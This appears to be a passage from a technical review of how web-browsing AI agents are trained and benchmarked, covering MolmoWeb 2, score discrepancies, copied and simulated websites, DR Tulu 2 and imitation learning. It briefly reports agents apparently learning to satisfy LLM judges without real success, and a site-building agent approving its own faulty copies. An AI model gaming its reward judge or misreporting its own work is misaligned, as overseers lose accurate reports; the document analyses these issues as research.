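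The judge's mistakes also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge passes 10% of failures at random, it has a 34% chance of passing at least one of four failed attempts. The true share of solved tasks is therefore probably lower than 90%.

### MolmoWeb 2

Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2 in December 2026, in versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Its training recipe resembles OpenWebRL's but uses much more data. Local Model Watch's *Ai2のMolmoWeb2-9B* (2026), which reports on Ai2's documentation for the 9-billion-parameter version, describes two rounds of supervised fine-tuning on trajectories from other models, followed by GRPO on live websites. The 20,000 practice tasks are about nine times as many as OpenWebRL used. At each step the agent sees the current screenshot and a text record of its last 30 actions.

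Reinforcement learning raised the 27B model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 64.8% to 75.3%, and the share of Odysseys tasks it completed perfectly from 37.8% to 46.0%, according to Le Fil IA's summary, *MolmoWeb 2*. The 10.5-point gain on Online-Mind2Web is about half of OpenWebRL's 20 points, but the MolmoWeb 2 model started from a much higher score and had fewer failures left to fix. Reinforcement learning eliminated about 30% of the failures that remained after imitation, compared with about 38% for OpenWebRL. On the longer Odysseys tasks, it eliminated only 13% of MolmoWeb 2's remaining failures.

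The smaller versions also do well. The 4B model scores 60.3% on Online-Mind2Web. The 9B model scores 66.8% on Online-Mind2Web, up from 29.9% for the Qwen3.5-9B model that Ai2 started from, and 38.5% on Odysseys, up from 3.7%. Those gains combine the effects of imitation and practice.

Despite its specialised training, the 27B version of MolmoWeb 2 trails GLM-5.3 Flash, a general-purpose model with open weights, on three sets of web tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash leads by 95.4% to 94.2% on WebVoyager, by 47.3% to 41.6% on WebTailBench2, and narrowly on DeepShop. Ai2 also states in its documentation that logins and payments were not a focus of the training, and asks users not to give the agent passwords or card details, as Local Model Watch notes.

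### Two scores for the same model

A Korean forum post, *MolmoWeb 2*, points out that an appendix to Ai2's technical report gives a second, much lower pair of scores for the 27B model. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys (perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb 2 27B before reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| MolmoWeb 2 27B, headline score | 75.3% | 46.0% |
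| MolmoWeb 2 27B, appendix score | 63.0% (57.3–68.3) | 34.5% (28.0–41.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% | 44.5% |

MolmoWeb 2 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from early 2026, on both benchmarks by the headline scores, but behind it on both by the appendix scores.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps of 12.3 and 11.5 points, since both headline scores lie outside the appendix intervals. Those intervals account only for variation in which tasks are chosen, and both evaluations used the same benchmark. The forum poster guesses that Ai2 used different settings for the two evaluations, perhaps a stricter judge, a lower step limit or a browser that more sites blocked.

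The appendix row may instead describe the model before reinforcement learning, since its scores are within 2 to 4 points of that model's. The numbers fit either explanation. If the difference comes from the settings, changing them can move the score by as much as the whole reinforcement learning stage did. If the row describes the earlier model, the headline scores stand and the appendix scores don't measure the finished agent.

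In either case, the gain from practice is a better guide than the comparison with Claude. A before-and-after comparison is informative if one team tests both versions in the same way and at about the same time. Comparisons between agents from different teams rarely meet that condition.

### How much a score can move by chance

Online-Mind2Web has only 300 tasks, so an agent that scores 67% on it has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 72%. If two agents score around that level in separate tests, their scores must differ by roughly 7.5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. DeepShop has half as many tasks, so its scores are noisier. A task-by-task comparison can detect smaller differences, but it requires each agent's result on every task.

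OpenWebRL's 20-point gain on Online-Mind2Web is far above this threshold, and MolmoWeb 2's 10.5-point gain also exceeds it. MolmoWeb 2's 8.2-point gain on Odysseys does not, because that benchmark has only 200 tasks, which raises the threshold to nearly 10 points. It is still reasonable to believe that MolmoWeb 2 improved on both benchmarks, since both scores rose.

The usual confidence intervals leave out other sources of random variation. According to the forum post, Ai2 ran each benchmark once and averaged three rounds of judging. Averaging reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency, but if a page failed to load during the run, all three verdicts are about the same failed attempt. A second run would have had different failures. A second training run from the same starting point would also have produced a different model, but few teams can afford one to measure the difference.

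### Blocked sites and old tasks

Scores also depend on what happens when a website blocks the agent. Because the hosted browser service behind OpenWebRL's official scores costs money, Yang and colleagues also report a success rate that excludes *aborted* tasks, where the page blocked the agent or the browser disconnected.

Suppose that websites block the agent on 60 of 300 tasks and it completes 160 of the other 240. It scores 67% if the blocked tasks are left out and 53% if they count as failures. The 67% estimates the agent's ability on sites it can access, while the 53% is closer to what someone without a hosted browser would experience. A hosted browser would get past some of the blocks and change the score. Leaving out blocked tasks can also overstate the agent's ability if the sites that block it are harder to use than the rest.

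The WebHarbor project found that 22% of the original WebVoyager tasks are outdated. An agent can therefore score 94% only if the testers have repaired or removed most of those tasks, or if the judge accepts answers to questions that no longer make sense. The OpenWebRL paper also takes many of its scores for rival agents from earlier publications, so those agents were tested on earlier versions of the same websites.

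### The same agent at 67% and 28%

The largest known discrepancy in scores is for OpenWebRL's 8B model. Yang and colleagues scored it at 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web with 30 steps and 69.7% with 50. Ai2 got 28.3% when it tested the model for comparison with MolmoWeb 2, according to Local Model Watch. That is about 10 points lower than Yang and colleagues' score for the same model before any web training.

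A gap of around 40 points is too large to be sampling error. Ai2 used GPT-6 Luna as the judge, which may be much stricter than the older model that scored the original results. The websites had changed over several months, and more of them may have blocked Ai2's browser. A software mistake could also have lowered the scores. According to the forum post, MolmoWeb 2 scores lower when the prompt format differs from the one used in its training, even though everything appears to work, and a similar mistake could easily affect a competitor's model.

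The problem is harder to see on the other benchmarks in Ai2's table, because Ai2 didn't retest OpenWebRL on them. The WebVoyager and DeepShop scores match those in the original paper, one from the 50-step test and the other from the 30-step test. In the table, OpenWebRL appears to nearly tie with MolmoWeb 2's 9B version on DeepShop and do far worse on Online-Mind2Web, but those two scores came from different teams using different methods.

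Claude Opus 4.6's scores show a similar spread. Ai2 measured it at 65.8% on Online-Mind2Web. Steel.dev, which sells hosted browsers, lists the same model at 90.5% on its leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*. That result used a harness called Agent Browser Protocol, whose developer published the results of all 300 tasks. The leaderboard also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and a system from the company Browser-Use at 97.0%, but Steel.dev warns that some of the judges differ and the scores are not directly comparable.

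MolmoWeb 2's 75.3% is therefore not the best score on the benchmark. These results also suggest that Online-Mind2Web is becoming so easy that it can't distinguish the strongest agents from one another, at least with a good harness and these teams' judges. The *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard run at Princeton might have offered a more neutral comparison, but its maintainers have paused adding new models while they work on measuring agents' reliability.

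### What the leading companies disclose

Outsiders can't tell how much practice on live websites has improved the best commercial agents. In VentureBeat's *Ai2 releases MolmoWeb, an open-weight visual web agent*, Ai2 researcher Gupta describes the browser agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as capable but closed, with undisclosed training and architecture. Gupta works for a competitor, but the description is largely fair. When OpenAI introduced the model behind its Operator agent in January 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the practice tasks or the scores before and after that stage. Steel.dev notes that even the raw test results behind GPT-5.4's 93.0% are not public.

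ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has disclosed more about its UI-TARS-2 agent. Yang and colleagues report that ByteDance trained it in a sandbox for computer use with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that trains a second network to predict rewards. However, they found no public weights, data or code.

OpenWebRL and MolmoWeb 2 are much more open, with published weights, data and code. However, both used a closed OpenAI model to decide which attempts to reward. OpenWebRL also trained an open judge that worked about as well. Repeating MolmoWeb 2's training exactly requires paying for its judge, GPT-6 Luna, and will become impossible if OpenAI withdraws that model.

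## Can copies or simulations of websites replace the live ones?

In October 2026, OpenAI stopped letting its most advanced models use the live web during training after a series of incidents, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now work with a stored version of the web, Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

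OpenAI's reasons were safety and security, but a substitute also solves several problems that make live training hard. The trainer can reset it, run hundreds of copies at once and check its database to see whether an order went through, and no real shop receives the order.

Substitutes for a live website differ in how much of the real site they keep. Developers can run a copy of the site's own software, play back recordings of its traffic, rebuild the site from scratch, or have a model generate each page as the agent acts. All of these risk a *sim-to-real gap*, the performance an agent loses when it moves from the copies or simulations it trained on to live websites.

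The direct way to compare training on live sites with training on a substitute is to train the same model separately on each, then test both versions on live sites. Many studies only compare an agent's scores on copies and on live sites. That can mislead, because copies have no CAPTCHAs and their pages always load, so they are easier even for agents that never trained on them. *WebHarbor* tested four such agents on its copies of the 15 WebVoyager sites, and they scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher than on the real ones. The agents ranked in the same order on both, so the copies were still useful for comparing them.

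### Running the real software

Self-hosted copies, such as WebArena's GitLab, preserve the most of a live site's behavior, because their menus, permissions and error messages work as they do in any real installation. But researchers can self-host only software that anyone may install, which rules out sites such as Amazon's shop. This is one reason these collections contain so few sites.

Some of the first large gains from reinforcement learning came from such sites. *WebRL* (2025) raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on WebArena-Lite from 4.8% to 42.4%. Whenever the agent failed a task, a language model wrote similar new ones, and *WebRL* kept those that seemed neither too easy nor too hard. The new tasks had no programmed checks, so a model trained as a judge scored the agent's attempts. *WebRL* also limited how much each round of training could change the agent,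 to keep it from forgetting earlier skills.

Wei and colleagues' WebAgent-R1 reached 44.8% on the same benchmark by the simpler method of practising on a fixed set of tasks with programmed checks. The two agents' scores differ by only about four of the 165 test tasks, which could easily be chance, so the other agent's elaborate curriculum may not have been necessary.

The main difficulty with self-hosted sites is that each rollout needs its own copy if the agents change the site, and a full web shop with its database takes up a lot of disk space and starts slowly. *WEBSERV* (2025) cut the storage these copies need by a factor of about 240 and the time to launch one by a factor of about 5, so a single machine can run more than 200 at once. Its browser also waits for the page to settle before the agent's next step, which removes some of the timing problems of live sites.

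WebRL and WebAgent-R1 trained and tested their agents on the same few sites. Their results show that reinforcement learning works well when the website doesn't change, but they don't show whether what the agents learned transfers to unfamiliar sites.

### Playing back recorded traffic

Recordings cover far more sites. When a browser opens a page, it sends the site dozens of requests for text, images and code, and the site responds to each. *Weblica*, a project by researchers at Apple, records these requests and responses. A local program later takes the place of the website and answers each request with the recorded response. The agent sees the real page as it was on the day of the recording.

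The lookup fails if the request differs from the recorded one, and many requests contain something that changes on every visit. A search for a sofa might include the search term, the current time and a session number. The next visitor's search for a sofa has a different time and session number, so it doesn't match the recording.

Weblica finds these changing parts automatically. An agent browses the site while the software records everything. The software then plays the session back and pairs each request that fails to match with the most similar recorded one. The parts that differ are probably timestamps or session tokens, so the software writes a rule for that site to ignore them. It also makes up responses for requests that don't affect the page, such as visitor statistics. Finally, an agent attempts the task with the network disconnected, and the recording is kept only if the agent succeeds.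 This produced 15,600 recorded environments, each with a task.

A recording becomes less reliable when the agent leaves the recorded path. If the recording contains a search for "black leather sofa" and the agent types "leather couch", no stored response matches exactly, so the software tries progressively looser matches. A loose match might return the results for the recorded search, and then the agent learns that its choice of words doesn't matter. If nothing matches, the page can't load, and a reasonable action looks like a mistake. An agent trained with reinforcement learning has to try different routes, so it will run into these gaps more often than one that only repeats the recorded route.

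Recordings also work poorly for anything the agent changes. The response to "show my cart" depends on what is in the cart, and the recording contains only the carts that the first agent filled. Keeping only recordings in which an agent could complete the task offline also removes many sites with complicated behaviour.

For these reasons, the Weblica researchers added 2,810 invented websites. A coding agent, Claude Code, wrote each one around a particular skill, such as picking a date or filling in a form, and checked its work with screenshots. The researchers also gave it a randomly chosen subject, from aviation to zoology, and one of 961 visual styles, because the generated sites looked much alike without an assigned subject and style. The sites have no server, but they can save a cart in the browser during a session.

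The trained model gained nearly as much on live sites as on invented ones:

| | Invented test sites | Live sites (average of three benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 56.9% | 24.8% |
| Weblica-8B | 70.6% | 35.6% |
| Gain | 13.7 points | 10.8 points |

The model's final score is 35 points higher on the invented sites than on live ones. The gap was already 32 points before training, so most of it reflects how easy the invented sites are. About four fifths of the gain from training carried over to live sites. Some of that gain came from imitation, because the researchers first trained the model on 51,700 successful trajectories from a larger model.

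The researchers also trained one version only on recordings and one only on invented sites. Both improved a lot, but the version trained on invented sites did better on most of the four benchmarks. This is surprising because the recordings contain real pages, but a simple site that responds to everything the agent tries may be better practice than a realistic one that works only along certain routes. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) later used both kinds of site to train a single 8-billion-parameter model for browsers, phones and desktop computers. It scored 39.1% on Online-Mind2Web, nearly the same as Weblica-8B's 39.2%.

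Comparing these scores with another team's can't settle whether practice on live sites is better. Yang and colleagues reported 67.0% for their 4-billion-parameter agent after live practice, but Ai2 measured the 8-billion-parameter version of that agent at only 28.3%.

Serving the pages locally cut the time for a browser action from about 1.5 seconds to between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds. Overall training became only 30% to 40% faster, because the GPUs still have to run and update the model.

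### Rebuilding real sites

A rebuilt site is new code that imitates a particular real site. In REAL, Garg and colleagues built replicas of 11 popular sites, including Omnizon, which resembles Amazon, and Staynb, which resembles Airbnb. Each replica uses the browser's storage to save every change the agent makes. After an attempt, a program compares the changes in storage with a list of expected changes, and only tasks that ask for an answer in words need a judge. The program can also give partial credit for subtasks in 63 of the 112 tasks, which helps with the problem of having only one score for a long rollout.

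The trainer can switch on slow responses or errors through the web address, so an agent can practise handling the same fault as often as necessary. Live sites don't offer this control. But the agent starts out logged in and never sees a CAPTCHA, so it gets no practice with either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that Garg and colleagues tested in 2025, completed 41% of the tasks.

*WebHarbor* is much larger, with 153 sites and 3,518 tasks. Copying all of Amazon would be impossible, so the builders start from a list of tasks and copy only the pages, data and functions that those tasks need. A coding agent explores the real site in a browser, writes a working version with a small database, and tries the tasks. When it finds something missing, such as the code to save a form, it adds that and starts again. The copy also includes products that nearly meet a task's requirements, so that a web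 agent asked to find a particular sofa can't succeed just because the site has only one.

People then check the result, because coding agents overlook many faults. In a trial with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had buttons that did nothing or functions that were too shallow. Each site went through two or three rounds of review, which took one to two hours per round. For 153 sites, that is about 300 to 900 hours of volunteers' time.

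The finished copies let agents practise tasks that live training mostly leaves out. About 32% of the tasks require logging in, and 36% make lasting changes, such as a booking or a new address. A copy resets in about seven seconds. The builders replaced some features that are hard to copy, such as interactive maps and live price tickers, with simplified or static versions.

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removes the human reviewers. One agent explores the real site, records what each page looks like before and after an action, and builds the copy from these records. A second agent, which can't edit the code, then compares the copy with the records. If it finds a fault in a button, for example, and the records show how the button should behave, it sends the fault back for repair. If the records don't show this, the first agent returns to the real site to check.

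The building agent approved its own work in 219 of 229 recorded checks, but the second agent's separate check found real discrepancies in 39 of the 229. On one site, the building agent approved a copy that was still loading images from the internet.

Copying a site automatically is cheap, but it doesn't always work. Xie and colleagues recorded an average of $2.63 per site in fees for the models that built and checked the copies. The full cost is higher because the records leave out some model calls and the cost of running the browsers. Of 85 attempts to build a copy, 59 passed, 15 failed because the real site blocked the agent, 6 failed for other reasons, and 5 had no report. An automatic copier therefore has some of the same trouble with bot detection as an agent that trains on the live site, but only while it builds the copy.

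Copies that look right may still not work. On five sites copied by both WebAnything and WebHarbor, the WebAnything versions looked closer to the originals. Human reviewers who didn't know which copy was which preferred them in 12 of 14 comparisons and called the other two ties. But the WebAnything copies passed 19 of 30 functional tests, compared with 23 for WebHarbor. Five sites are too few to rank the two methods, but the results show that appearance and function have to be checked separately.

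Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* says that if a practice site has buttons that don't respond, the agent learns a single "happy path" through it and fails as soon as a real site behaves differently. The lab trains its agents in simulated sites because a half-trained agent on the open web might delete data or buy something for $5,000. It considers realistic pages that respond to every action essential, along with plenty of varied data, correct checks of success, and infrastructure that doesn't time out or reset unreliably. The advice is sensible and based on practical experience, but the lab gives no figures for how well its agents' skills transfer to live sites.

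WebAnything has been used for imitation but not yet for reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,856 trajectories from their copies. The number of tasks it completed on REAL, which is itself a set of replicas, rose from 22 to 31 of 91. Odysseys, which uses live websites, provides limited evidence that the training transfers. On 44 of its easier tasks, the average share of checklist items the model met rose from 19.7% to 26.0%, and the number of tasks it completed perfectly rose from two to four.

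Copying a website also raises legal questions that visiting it does not. Xie and colleagues point out that a public page can still be protected by copyright, trademarks and terms of service. A research group may be able to use a copy internally but not publish it, which makes its results harder for others to reproduce. Copies also go out of date. After a shop redesigns its website, an agent can still train on the old copy, but it is then practising on a version the shop no longer uses. Xie and colleagues haven't tested how much work it takes to keep their copies up to date.

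### Copies against live sites with the same starting model

*WebHarbor* came closest to a direct comparison between copies and live sites. It started with the 4-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues had trained on 412 demonstrations for OpenWebRL, then continued with reinforcement learning on copied sites instead of live ones. It used the same algorithm, harness and GPT-4.1 judge as OpenWebRL. The agent practised on 2,288 tasks from 123 copied sites, while OpenWebRL had used a similar number from 704 live sites.

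| Success rate | After demonstrations | Live practice | Practice on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebArena, agent has to log in | 21.2% | 16.8% | 26.1% |
| WebHarbor test tasks | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

The first two rows suggest that copies can replace live sites completely. The agent that practised on copies did better on live websites than the one that practised on live websites, even though none of its copies were of WebVoyager sites.

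However, the live scores in the first two columns come from Yang and colleagues' paper. The WebHarbor team measured only its own agent, months later and through a different browser setup. For WebVoyager, it used GPT-4.1 as the judge, while Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o. Such changes could easily produce differences of 7.1 and 3.4 points, since other teams' scores for the same agent have been far apart.

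The comparison also omits situations that copies fail to reproduce. The WebHarbor team excluded attempts invalidated by a CAPTCHA or similar fault, and only 139 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks were valid for all three agents. If practice on copies leaves an agent unable to handle a blocked page, these scores wouldn't show it. The training set also included copies of most Online-Mind2Web websites, so although the tasks were different, the agent may have learned where those sites keep their filters.

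A better comparison uses only the tasks that all three agents could attempt. On the 128 of these that asked for information, the agent that practised on copies scored 15.1 points higher than the model after training on demonstrations. This difference is smaller than the 23 points in the table, but too large to be chance. So practice on copies does help on live websites, at least for looking things up, but it remains uncertain whether it helps more than live practice.

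In the last three rows, where programs checked the results, live practice seems to have made the model worse at tasks on self-hosted and copied sites. Its score on the WebHarbor tasks fell from 29.1% to 19.7%, which is also what the original model scored before any web training. This drop is larger than chance would explain, though the drops on WebArena could be chance. Many of these tasks involve accounts, bookings or settings. OpenWebRL's live practice had to avoid accounts and purchases, so the model may have lost skills it didn't use there.

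Practice on copies avoided that loss, but its gains over training on demonstrations alone were only 0.9, 2.7 and 4.9 points, all small enough to be due to chance. The WebHarbor team emphasises the copy-trained agent's lead over OpenWebRL on tasks with logins and lasting changes, but most of that lead exists because live practice lowered OpenWebRL's score.

Success on the WebHarbor tasks rose by 6 points, from 35.5% to 41.5%, when an agent judge scored them, but by only 0.9 points when a program checked them. The agent may have learned to produce answers that satisfy judges, since a GPT-4.1 judge supplied its training reward. The team acknowledges that the programs may also reject some valid solutions. In either case, training did not use the main advantage of a copy, which is that a program can check the database and reward the agent only for what it actually did. Training with that reward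 might have produced larger gains on bookings and account settings.

### Having a model imagine the pages

A *world model* lets an agent train without a website. It takes the current page and the agent's action and generates a prediction of the next page. The agent chooses its next action based on that prediction, and the process repeats until the rollout ends. Some agents also consult a world model while working on a real task, but here it is used only for training.

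*DynaWeb* (2026) trains a world model to predict web pages as text, then lets the agent practise inside it with online reinforcement learning. It also mixes in expert trajectories recorded on real pages, which made training more stable and reduced the amount of practice needed. The method improved open models on WebArena and on WebVoyager, which uses live websites, so at least some of what the agents learned from predicted pages applied to real ones.

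A site simulated by a world model can't block the agent, and orders placed on it harm nobody. The agent can practise on any kind of site the world model has learned about, without anyone having to build it. But no part of the page comes from the real site, so the agent can learn things that are false.

A world model's mistakes build up over a rollout. If it gets each page right 95% of the time, all the pages are right in 77% of five-step rollouts but only 60% of ten-step ones. After the first wrong page, the agent is practising on a site that differs from the real one. Short rollouts are therefore more reliable, but they can't teach an agent to keep track of a long task.

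The world model's mistakes are also likely to make websites seem more reliable than they are. It predicts what usually happens, and on most shopping sites a filter works when the agent clicks it. In the real sofa task, some of the filters had no useful effect, and the agent had to notice this and open the products instead. A simulated shop would probably show a list of black leather sofas after every click on the filter. The agent would then succeed, and GRPO would reinforce trusting the filter without checking.

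Faults like this can make training rewards almost meaningless. In the simulation that Hashmi and colleagues used, the judge passed about half of the attempts to find the cheapest suitable item, but no attempt succeeded in a real browser. Anyone who trains an agent on imagined pages should therefore test it regularly on real or rebuilt sites.

World models also need GPU time to generate every page, while a browser mostly needs CPU time and has to wait for websites to respond. In systems where GPUs are already the bottleneck, generating pages could use up much of the time saved by not waiting.

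### A case where the gap disappeared

The clearest success for simulation comes from a related kind of agent, the *deep research agent*, which answers a difficult question by searching the web many times, reading the results and combining what it finds. It sends queries as text and receives text in return, so it doesn't have to operate web pages. Ai2's DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter deep research agent released in December 2026, practised entirely on a local collection of documents.

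A single attempt at a research question often involves more than 100 searches, and a training run can produce roughly 10 million, according to Ai2. Services that sell web search charge for each query and limit how many a customer can send per second. At 300 queries per second, 10 million would take at least nine hours, regardless of how many GPUs were used for training.

In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replace the search service with a system called DR-Anything. It starts from a collection of documents, such as scientific papers or company filings, and as few as 100 seeds, which can be names, facts or typical questions. For each seed, a research agent explores the collection, gathers facts, and writes a question with criteria for grading the answer. The system then predicts which searches an agent would try for that question, runs them once on the live web, and stores the pages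 they return.

This last step matters because an agent needs to train with documents that don't contain the answer as well as ones that do. Almost any search would succeed if the local collection held only documents with the answer, while a good search might find nothing if it held only a general source such as Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues compared these choices using the same questions, and training with the collected web pages gave better results than training with a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

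They also carried out the direct comparison, training the same model once with live search and once with local search, and testing both with live search:

| | Untrained | Trained with live search | Trained with local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with live search | 27.5% | 35.4% | 38.2% |
| Cost of search during training | | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Waiting for search per rollout | | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

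The agent that practised locally led by 2.8 points on the live web. That lead may be chance, but the result rules out a large gap in the other direction. Searching cost about 260 times less, and waiting time was about 230 times shorter. The $17.52 covers only the searches that built the collection. The full cost of the environment also includes the computing that the research agent used to write the questions.

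These savings allowed DR Tulu 2 to train with up to 150 tool calls per attempt, while some earlier open agents had trained with as few as 10. It averaged 49.3% across ten research benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open agent. Its training used only reinforcement learning, without demonstrations from a larger model.

Chen and colleagues trained agents with two local search programs. The agent trained with the weaker program, which was the less accurate simulation, became more persistent and did better on the live web. A poor search program often misses the right document, so the agent has to rephrase its query and try again, and that habit is useful with any search engine.

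### Why clicking is harder to simulate than searching

Earlier agents trained with local search did show a gap, according to work by Wan and colleagues (2026) that Chen and colleagues cite. Chen and colleagues also note that agents trained on ready-made collections often did worse than agents trained with live search. So training with local search doesn't automatically transfer to live search, and how DR-Anything chooses its documents probably accounts for much of the difference.

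Even so, search is easy to simulate. A search program can return something for any query, whereas a recorded copy of a shopping site has no page for a button that nobody pressed during recording. Searches also don't affect later results, so the simulation doesn't need to store anything between queries. A simulated shop has to track the cart, the address, the chosen filters and the remaining stock.

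Mistakes in a rebuilt website can also harm training more than gaps in a local document collection. If the collection lacks a document, the agent can often find the fact elsewhere, and at worst the question becomes harder. If a rebuilt shop lacks the code behind its "add to cart" button, the correct action fails every time and training discourages it. If the shop accepts an order without a delivery address, training rewards the agent even when it leaves out the address.

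The live test for DR Tulu 2 was also fairly easy. The agent reached the web through a commercial search service that returned text, so it did not have to close a cookie banner, find a button that had moved or get past a CAPTCHA. The experiment shows that one text-based search tool can replace another during training. The difference is much larger for a web agent that trains on a tidy copy of a website and then has to use a live page full of advertisements, which may change while the model is choosing where to click.

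Copies also save less money when training web agents. OpenWebRL paid no search fees, and browsers made up only about an eighth of the roughly estimated cost of its main run. Local pages made Weblica's training 30% to 40% faster, which is useful but far from 230 times. The main reasons to use copies for web agents are that the trainer can repeat the same starting point, check the result and let the agent log in and place orders.

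The evidence from web agents is mixed, perhaps because how well a substitute works depends on which mistakes it rewards. WebHarbor's sites look slightly wrong and have static maps, yet the agent trained on them improved on live websites because people had checked that the functions behind the buttons worked. Hashmi and colleagues' simulation accepted commands that a real browser would refuse, and its agent failed completely on the hardest tasks. DR Tulu 2 learned more from a search program that was worse than the real one. A substitute can be simpler or more frustrating than the live web and still be good practice, but an agent rewarded for actions that would fail on a real site has to unlearn them there.

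## How far does imitating demonstrations get?

Training a new model on recordings of successful attempts on real websites avoids many of these false lessons, because the pages and their responses are genuine. The model does not visit the sites itself during training.

Supervised fine-tuning reduces a *loss*. Each recorded token adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.3, so training changes the model most where it gave the recorded token a low probability.

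A model can't place real orders while it learns from recorded demonstrations, and no GPU has to wait for a page to load. A judge may still have to pick out the successful recordings, but it finishes before training begins, so the model can't learn to exploit its mistakes. The trainer can also remove recordings with website failures in advance. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on deep research agents, filtered its recordings, discarded those with invalid tool results or wrong answers, and kept 33,000.

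Supervised fine-tuning is also more stable than reinforcement learning, because its recordings stay the same after a bad update. In reinforcement learning, a bad update produces worse rollouts, and the next update has to learn from those.

### How small mistakes grow

Suppose a model has learned to choose the right action 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. It would complete about 74% of 15-step tasks, 55% of 30-step tasks (0.98^30) and 36% of 50-step tasks.

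This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because an agent can often go back after a wrong click. But it is too optimistic in another, because the 98% applies to pages like those in the demonstrations. A wrong click can lead to a page that no demonstrator visited, where the model is more likely to make another mistake, which can take it even further from the demonstrated pages.

Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the damage in 2010. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it:

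J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the expected total cost of the trained policy over T steps, and J(π\*) is the demonstrator's. Each step's cost is between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the model's action differs from the demonstrator's, measured in the situations the demonstrator encounters.

The bound grows with the square of the task's length because one mistake can cause others. With ε = 0.02, a model makes an average of 0.6 mistakes in 30 steps if no mistake affects later steps. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average rises to 7.7 wrong steps out of 30 and 25.6 out of 60, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wrong steps. The bound for the 30-step task is looser, at 18 wrong steps, but Ross and colleagues note that on some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of the length.

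Mistakes do less damage if the demonstrator knows how to recover from them. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. The bound then becomes J(π\*) + uTε, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps T if u stays small. With u = 3 and ε = 0.02, the extra cost over 30 steps is at most 1.8. However, ε must now be the error rate in the situations the trained model itself reaches, so the model needs to have learned what to do after its own mistakes.

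In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method for this, the current model attempts the task, and the demonstrator gives the action it would have taken in each situation the model reached. The trainer adds those answers to the data and trains the model again. A stronger model could be the demonstrator for a web agent, but the half-trained agent would again be acting on live websites, with the same problems of being blocked and possibly placing unwanted orders.

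Most projects instead hope that the demonstrator's recordings include enough recoveries from mistakes. These recoveries help, but a small model doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as a large one.

### 145,000 demonstrations from a team of models

*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on 145,603 demonstrations without reinforcement learning. Two larger models produced the demonstrations together. One operated the browser, while the other planned, gave instructions and checked whether each action had worked. If the browser model got stuck in a loop, the planner changed the plan, so the recording also included a way out.

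The small model learned only from the browser model's reasoning and actions, so it had to do alone what had taken two models. This makes it much cheaper to use. The researchers estimate that it costs 2.5 cents per WebVoyager task, compared with about 30 cents for an agent built on GPT-5.

The model also learned from the demonstrations when to stop. The planner halted each attempt before a purchase, a message to a stranger or any other step that needs the user's permission, and the browser model output the reason for stopping. The data contains no examples of what to do after that point.

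Awadallah and colleagues put the cost at about $1 per demonstration, or roughly $145,000 for the whole set. The cost depends heavily on the task because failure rates differ. Only 9% of attempts to shop for a single item and 3% of flight searches passed the checks. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, a usable flight demonstration costs about $33. Hosted browsers raised the pass rates to 35% for shopping and 11% for flights.

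This makes the collection lean towards easy tasks. About 70% of the recordings come from open-ended exploration of random websites, where a successful attempt took five or six actions on average. Only about 1% come from shopping lists of three to seven items, which took about 51 actions. The agent therefore trains least on long tasks, where mistakes have the most time to build up.

Some of the recordings are also failures. Three model-based checks filtered the attempts, and together they passed 16.7% of those that people judged unsuccessful and rejected 18.4% of the successful ones. If half of all attempts succeed, about 17% of the kept recordings are failures.

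Fara-7B scored 73.5% on WebVoyager, but human annotators who checked its attempts in a separate run put its success rate at 62%. It scored much lower on harder benchmarks, with 34.1% on Online-Mind2Web and 26.2% on DeepShop.

### The first MolmoWeb

Ai2 released its first MolmoWeb agents in March 2026 (The AI Economy, *Ai2 Launches MolmoWeb to Challenge Closed Web Agents with Open Source*, 2026). *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes 278,500 trajectories, of which 116,000 are short segments, such as filling in one form, taken mostly from longer human recordings. Ai2 added over ten million examples of finding items on a screenshot or answering questions about it, and used no reinforcement learning.

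| | Demonstrations | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 145,600 | 73.5% | 34.1% | 26.2% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 278,500 | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MolmoWeb's main teacher | | 85.6% | 44.8% | 55.3% |

MolmoWeb stayed 7 to 13 points below its teacher. Imitation is only part of the reason, since the teacher is presumably a much larger model. The teacher also had an easier task because it read the page's accessibility tree and chose elements by number, whereas MolmoWeb has to read a screenshot and click in the right place.

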